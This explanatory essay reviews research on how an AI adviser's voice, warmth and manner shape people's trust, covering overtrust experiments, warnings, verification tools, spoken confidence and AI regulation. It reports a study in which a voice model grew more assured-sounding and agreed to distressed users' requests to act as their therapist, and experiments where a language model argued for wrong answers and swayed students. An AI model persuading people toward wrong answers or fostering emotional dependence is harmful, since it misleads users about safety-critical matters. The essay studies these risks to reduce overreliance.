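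Judy Edworthy, Elizabeth Hellier and colleagues in Britain worked out how to give such warnings the right degree of urgency in the early 1990s by changing one property of a warning sound at a time and asking listeners how urgent it seemed. Faster and higher-pitched sounds seemed more urgent, and speed had an especially strong effect. Ellen Haas and Edworthy later found that louder sounds also seemed more urgent. In 2002 Hellier and colleagues reported that the urgency of a spoken warning depends on both the word and its delivery, so a word such as "danger" seems more urgent when the speaker says it urgently.

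Designers use these results for what Edworthy called urgency mapping, which assigns the most urgent sounds to the most dangerous conditions. A pilot can then judge how serious a problem is before she has taken in the words. The ratings alone don't show that people respond correctly, and people learn to ignore urgent alarms when there are too many. But the tone carries information because an engineer has matched it to a hazard that the system measures.

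Ignoring such a voice can be disastrous. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an automatic collision-avoidance system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew obeyed the controller, but a cargo jet was also descending, as its own system had instructed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The system's instruction to climb was correct and drew on information that the controller lacked.

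A general assistant has nothing like urgency mapping. Its voice can sound equally assured about a recipe and a drug interaction, and developers may have little control over it. The model that Kim and colleagues tested had no settings for changing speed or pitch between replies, yet its delivery did change. In 38 scripted conversations, a distressed user ended with a request, such as asking the model to be her therapist or to check in on her every day. The model's final replies were about 24 words a minute faster, slightly lower in pitch and quieter than those at the start of the conversation. It agreed to the request in 58 percent of the spoken conversations.

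Faster, lower-pitched speech tends to sound more confident, as Kirkland and colleagues found with synthetic voices, though quieter speech may have the opposite effect. The shift in speech was modest, and part of it may reflect the different kind of question. But nobody designed it, and nothing suggests it matched the quality of the advice.

Some cars now have both sensor-based alerts and a chatbot that speaks. Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its in-car assistant in 2024, and Tesla added xAI's chatbot, Grok, in 2025. A collision alert in such a car sounds because a sensor has detected something ahead. If the driver asks the chatbot whether she can drive through a flooded underpass, the answer comes from the same loudspeakers, but the chatbot may have no measurement of the water.

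### Voices for self-diagnosis

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human-sounding voice makes people follow medical advice. In the experiment, 81 people in Germany received short descriptions of symptoms. They chose one of three diagnoses, heard an AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and chose again. Each person heard four recommendations in an expressive voice with breaths and an occasional "ähm", and four in a flat voice that was lower and slightly slower.

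Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of cases when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2 percent when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the human-sounding voice as more trustworthy.

Voices could still affect medical decisions. The estimates for switching are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and participants rated even the better voice as fairly artificial. The hesitations may also have reduced its advantage by making it sound less sure. The experiment also doesn't measure overreliance, because the researchers, who are not medical experts, did not score any diagnosis as correct.

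The effect of agreement may be more worrying. When the AI agreed with people, their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale, while disagreement barely lowered it. If someone wrongly believes that her chest pain is heartburn and an assistant agrees, she will be surer of it and perhaps slower to seek help. Measuring only how often people change their minds would miss this harm.

### A friendly robot that gets the medicine wrong

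A machine's warmth seems to do little to preserve people's trust once they see it make a serious mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025) describes a study of older adults and a care robot that handled medication. People liked the robot better when it behaved kindly, including by touch. But when it made a medication error, their trust fell significantly, however warm it had been.

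In the online videos, by contrast, a robot's ability to speak almost eliminated the effect of its faults. The stakes may explain the difference, since a robot that malfunctions in a video threatens nobody's health. It also matters that people knew about the medication error. Someone who takes the wrong tablet at home may not find out for days, if ever, and until then she has to judge the robot mostly by its kind manner.

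In a second study that Masala and Giorgi describe, a robot gave older adults advice about supplements and then about medicines. People trusted it less on medicines if it had only provided information about the supplements, but if it had recommended particular supplements, they went on trusting it when it recommended medicines for more severe conditions. Its recommendations on a minor matter apparently made people more willing to trust it on a serious one, although being right about vitamins is weak evidence of being right about prescription drugs.

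### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have changed only an adviser's voice, included advice known to be wrong, and measured what people did in a task where safety was at stake. The self-diagnosis experiment included no advice known to be wrong. The Battleship experiment compared two voices and included wrong advice, but only the outcome of a game was at stake. In the German smart-speaker experiments, some of the false answers were dangerous, but participants did not have to act on them. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a simulated disaster in which a robot gave hints about which casualties to treat first. The researchers varied whether people thought a human or an AI controlled the robot, but did not vary its voice.

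A CPR mannequin would make such an experiment fairly safe. Volunteers could follow the same spoken instructions in a calm, commanding or hesitant voice. For some, the voice would set a pace of 70 compressions a minute instead of the recommended 100 to 120. Sensors would record how fast they pressed and whether they abandoned the bad pace, so the researchers wouldn't need to ask them about trust. The researchers would have to teach every volunteer the correct pace before sending them home.

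## What brings trust back into line with reliability?

The volunteers in such an experiment would learn the correct pace afterwards, but most people who follow an assistant's advice are never corrected, so researchers have looked for other ways to limit overtrust. A good remedy reduces how often people follow wrong advice more than it reduces how often they follow right advice. Many experiments don't fully test this, either because all the advice in them was wrong or because they measured trust instead of decisions.

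### How trust grows when nothing goes wrong

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, simulated how trust changes over weeks of use. They asked 110 people to imagine going away for 28 days and leaving a feeding robot with their cat, which could survive only two and a half days without food. Each day, participants chose between a safari, with pictures and facts about the jungle, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row.

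Average trust rose from 5.0 out of 10 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. By the end, 58 percent of the cats had died. Checking every other day, or three or four times a week, would have caught the failure in time, but participants' average fell from 3.2 checks in the first week to 2.3 in the third.

It is debatable whether this was overtrust. A robot that has worked for three weeks deserves more trust than a new one, and Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find the test unfair. But a long run of successes is only evidence that failures are rare. A failure in the fourth week would have been as harmful as one in the first, because the cat depended on the robot just as much.

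Participants had also seen a video of the robot and some customer reviews before the trip, and the researchers varied whether these were good or bad. People who saw the robot fail in the video started with much lower trust than those who saw it succeed (3.5 compared with 6.5). After a week of reliable feeding, the gap was less than a point. Neither the video nor the reviews reliably changed how often people checked or how many cats died. The effect of a warning that people see only once, when they set up an assistant, may fade in the same way.

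Ullrich and colleagues suggest that designers could build in small, harmless failures, such as a coffee machine that overfills the cup about one time in three, so that people keep monitoring the machine. They didn't test this, and they admit that it would annoy users and damage the manufacturer's reputation. The idea suits advice even less well, because planted mistakes would make people trust a highly accurate assistant less than it deserves, and a planted mistake about the weather doesn't show how accurate the assistant is on drug doses. The researchers also propose subtler signs of imperfection, such as clumsy grammar, but note that these might make a machine more likeable.

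### Telling people the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI adviser is without finding out the right answers. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them in writing with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the adviser was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. It then always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth, which the student had originally answered correctly and felt very sure about.

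Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. Some students received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Among those who had conversations, the shares who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question were as follows:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
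| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference to whether students followed its advice. With feedback, students were much less likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong. But feedback also seems to have made them more likely to follow wrong advice from an adviser with a good record. They followed it 67 percent of the time with feedback and 38 percent without it. The planned tests did not compare those two figures directly, but a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of around 50.

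Feedback therefore calibrated students' trust to the adviser's record, but it did not help them spot the one occasion when a good adviser was wrong, which takes the harder skill of appropriate reliance. Students with the reliable adviser had a fair reason to listen to the fifth answer, because the first four had all been correct.

The students' choices in an earlier experiment are harder to defend. On the last question, which they felt unsure about, 61 percent agreed with an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, even with feedback. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can pick the other answer. The students had noticed the mistakes, rating how often the adviser was wrong at 5.6 out of 7.

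Conversation may have outweighed the bad record. In the larger experiment, advisers that could argue their case changed students' minds 42 percent of the time on the last question, compared with 17 percent for the one-line hint. All the advice was written, but an assistant that speaks fluently can also argue its case.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often incomplete even when it comes quickly. A driver whose navigation system sends her into a traffic jam finds out at once, but she never learns how long the other route would have taken. An assistant could report its own mistakes, for example by saying "Yesterday I told you the pharmacy closes at eight, but it closes at six." Unlike the maze robot's excuses, such reports would give the listener information about the assistant's accuracy, though they could cover only errors that someone had discovered.

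### Warnings

Most chatbots carry a short disclaimer saying that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* describes an experiment in which 500 American adults looked at five example conversations about health. Some saw only the usual disclaimer. Others first read cards that described particular risks and gave examples. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some people also read about how language models come to make such errors.

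The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and those about health lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining the causes of errors had no reliable additional effect. People who read the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot for health information than those who saw only the disclaimer. The averages were 3.85 and 3.97, a difference that could be chance.

Trust can fall without becoming better calibrated. If the cards put people off good and bad answers equally, their decisions would be no more selective. People did show some selectivity, because the cards made them favour web search more for medical questions but not for emotional companionship. But the experiment did not test whether people would reject a wrong answer. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of skill. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot's errors are hard to spot might reasonably feel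 less sure of herself and make better decisions as a result.

Experiments that score people's decisions have also had discouraging results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes one in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

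Giving people more information about the advice can increase overtrust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time, found a similar pattern with more detailed displays. Between two of its displays, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, and the share of incorrect advice they followed rose from 56.2 to 64.6 percent, though the second increase could be due to chance.

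Out of 100 decisions, people would make about 62 good ones with the first display and 67 with the second. The improvement comes almost entirely from people following a mostly accurate adviser more often. If the adviser were right only half the time and people behaved the same way, they would make about 56 good decisions with either display.

Warnings have further problems in speech. A line at the bottom of a screen doesn't slow the reader down, but a spoken disclaimer delays every answer and ends before the advice begins. If an assistant says the same sentence before every answer, listeners also can't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

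### Checking the answer

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State University. In the experiment, 477 people asked a chatbot a health question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

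The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the information, and others had to click it before they could continue. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, although this can't explain the behaviour of those who were required to click. A bigger limitation is that the chatbot's answers were all false. The experiment shows that checking can reduce belief in false claims, but not whether it also reduces belief in true ones.

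*The Decision to Verify* tested both. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right about half of them. They could search the web at any time, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for every question, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on how often participants checked. Checking seems to have been some people's habit rather than a response to suspicious answers.

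Opening ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, but consulting other AI tools did. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. The chatbot's wrong answers were the misleading answers that appeared most often in search results, so people who checked quickly might have found the same mistake. Web pages would probably help more with questions that have a clear answer on an official site.

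Spoken advice has no link or button to click, so a listener who wants to check it has to pick up a phone or ask the assistant whether it is sure. Asking the assistant relies on the system that made any mistake to catch it. An assistant could offer to check another source, but its statement that it had done so would be no more reliable than the evacuation robot's claim to know the closest exit.

A spoken check that people can't skip would be easier to design for a few dangerous subjects. Before answering a question about a second dose, for example, an assistant could ask the person to read the strength aloud from the packet. This would catch some misheard questions and give the person time to think. The extra time alone may help. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they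 had 10. A driver approaching a junction has less than 10 seconds to decide.

### Would a cooler manner help?

If friendliness makes people too trusting, a designer could make an assistant more reserved. *The Decision to Verify* gives this idea some support. Half of the participants had a chatbot that used praise, emotional language and emojis. Their estimated odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were about twice those of people with a neutral chatbot.

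But warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement with right answers. The odds of agreeing with those were about 1.9 times as high with the warm chatbot, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). So warmth may have made people more agreeable in general, in which case a cooler manner would also make them less likely to follow good advice.

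The same researchers found no such effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for an imaginary city's flood barriers. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It gave everyone the same arguments in either a warm or a neutral tone, and explained them either plainly or with comparisons to the person's job or hobbies.

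Between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, with no detectable difference between the four versions. The neutral assistant with plain explanations lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Yazan and colleagues suggest this assistant may have seemed cold but competent, while the praise and personal comparisons may have looked like attempts to persuade.

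The city was imaginary and the budget had no right answer, so the result shows persuasion rather than overreliance. The warmth came from words and emojis, which may affect people differently from a warm tone of voice. Still, a neutral manner clearly doesn't stop people from siding with a machine against experts.

### Less human voices and bodies

Milford and colleagues argue that medical AI for patients should be "xenomorphic", or openly unlike a human, which might prevent people from confusing it with a doctor. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues based their flat, mechanical voice on this idea, but the voice did not make people follow the system's diagnoses less. In the Battleship experiment, players did rely less on a robot that was often wrong when it had a mechanical voice. Neither experiment shows that a less human voice helps people reject wrong advice while still following right advice.

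A mechanical voice also has drawbacks. It can be harder to understand, so a listener may mishear "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty". People may also dislike the voice and stop using the assistant, which is a loss if its advice was usually right.

If a mechanical voice makes people equally less likely to follow right and wrong advice, it helps only when the adviser's accuracy is below the threshold above which, as described earlier, a commanding voice helps. When wrong advice does three times as much harm as right advice does good, that threshold is 75 percent. An assistant that is right less often than that shouldn't give such advice in any voice.

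Even less evidence supports making a robot's body less human. In the drone experiment, a motionless machine with cameras changed people's minds about as often as a humanoid did. Removing features can also make a robot's guidance less clear. The Georgia Tech team added arms to its robot because people couldn't understand directions from its movement alone.

### Slowing down only when unsure

A voice that changes with the system's confidence could in principle help people notice the answers most likely to be wrong. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) tested a simple version of this with 48 people. Participants read a sentence aloud, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed it and gave the result a confidence score. A synthetic voice then read the transcription back, and participants said whether it matched their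 sentence.

When the voice slowed from 200 to 140 words a minute only for low-confidence results, people judged correctly 85 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 80 percent when the voice always spoke at normal speed, 79 percent when a beep marked the uncertain results, and 76 percent when the voice was always slow. Only the difference between selective slowing and constant slow speech was statistically reliable. Selective slowing added 7 percent to the total time, compared with 20 percent for constant slow speech.

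This supports the earlier argument that a pause helps only if it carries information, but the experiment does not show that selective slowing is better than an ordinary voice. Selective slowing may also have worked largely because of the quality of the confidence score. In a pilot study, the chosen cut-off caught 85 percent of faulty results and wrongly flagged 25 percent of correct ones. At those rates, a person who ignored the words and reported an error whenever the voice slowed would be right between 75 and 85 percent of the time.

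The researchers had told participants what the change in speed meant, and participants knew what they themselves had said. Someone asking for medical advice has no original sentence to compare with the answer, and might take slow speech as a sign of politeness or care. The method would therefore need an explanation, as well as a model whose confidence predicts its mistakes well.

### Speaking the evidence

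Stating confidence in words avoids some of this ambiguity. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested spoken confidence and spoken sources, with 75 people in each of seven groups. Participants judged answers from a system that searched Wikipedia. The researchers selected questions so that the system was right half the time. Participants gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

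People who heard only the answer made the right decision 57.2 percent of the time. This rose to 68.1 percent when the voice also stated the system's confidence, such as "I am 37 percent confident". The researchers had first adjusted the stated confidence levels to match the system's actual accuracy more closely. Other groups also got the title of the Wikipedia article and some evidence from it.

| Information with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right decisions |
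|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confidence | 76% | 40% | 68.1% |
| Spoken confidence and one sentence of evidence | 85% | 34% | 75.6% |
| The same, on screen | 81% | 32% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a whole passage, on screen | 85% | 30% | 77.6% |

The figures for right answers can be calculated from the other two columns because half of the answers were right. Adding one spoken sentence of evidence made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Of the remedies discussed here, this one has the strongest research support for doing both in speech.

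Hearing more evidence did not lead to better decisions. People who heard the whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds, made the right decision only 70.4 percent of the time, not reliably better than with confidence alone. Nearly 65 percent found the spoken passage too long, while over 85 percent of those who read the same passage found its length about right. A shorter summary that included more facts didn't reliably help either. At least 80 percent of people said the confidence or evidence they received was helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which kind worked best.

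Even when the system spoke a sentence of evidence, people accepted about a third of its wrong answers, often because the evidence sounded relevant. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest. The sentence was about him but did not support the answer. Such cases made up about 60 percent of the errors in the groups that received evidence.

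González and colleagues also removed questions where the system was right but its evidence failed to show why, which made the evidence look more useful than it might be in practice. Modern language models can explain their answers far more fluently than this system could, even when the answers are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes research in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance.

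One way around persuasive explanations is to give people the evidence without the system's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI. Seeing only search results and the evidence the AI had found helped them when its verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Versions of the help that also relied on the AI's judgement tended to help most when it was right and do most harm when it was wrong. A voice assistant could read out the relevant line from a medicine's leaflet without adding a recommendation, though nobody seems to have tested this in speech.

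A screen could show the longer evidence while the voice gives a short answer, but González and colleagues compared hearing with reading and did not test the two together. A screen also doesn't guarantee safety, since people trusted Siri partly because of its screen and still chose dangerous actions. Drivers can't use a screen this way because they must watch the road.

### What the law requires

European law deals with some forms of manipulation and overreliance, but mostly not with unintended errors spoken in a convincing voice. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover a voice designed to frighten people into taking a useless drug, but it would be much harder to apply to a pleasant voice that reads out an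 unintended error.

The Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to help human supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk uses include sorting emergency calls and deciding which emergency patients need treatment first. But this duty is meant to help supervisors such as dispatchers, and doesn't directly protect a caller who trusts the voice too much.

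It also does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Since August 2026, disclosure rules have required companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The rules help against impersonation but do little for people who know they are talking to a machine and still trust it too much.

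In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users, including by voice. The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules were aimed mainly at emotional dependence, which is a different problem from believing a wrong answer about a drug.

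The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need consent from the person they are calling before using one. The ruling restricts unwanted calls, so it offers little protection to someone who calls a helpline or opens an app to ask for advice.

### What OpenAI has tested

In August 2024, OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice could make people's trust increasingly miscalibrated. The warning appeared in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI also reported there that some early testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it.

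In a study of more than 3,800 people, the company also tested whether the voice could change political opinions. The model's audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations. This suggests that in 2024 the voice was less persuasive than a person, but the study was about opinions and used an older model.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed this with a four-week trial, published in March 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, whichever version they had. The trial did not include planted errors, so it can't show whether the engaging voice made people more likely to act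 on a wrong answer.
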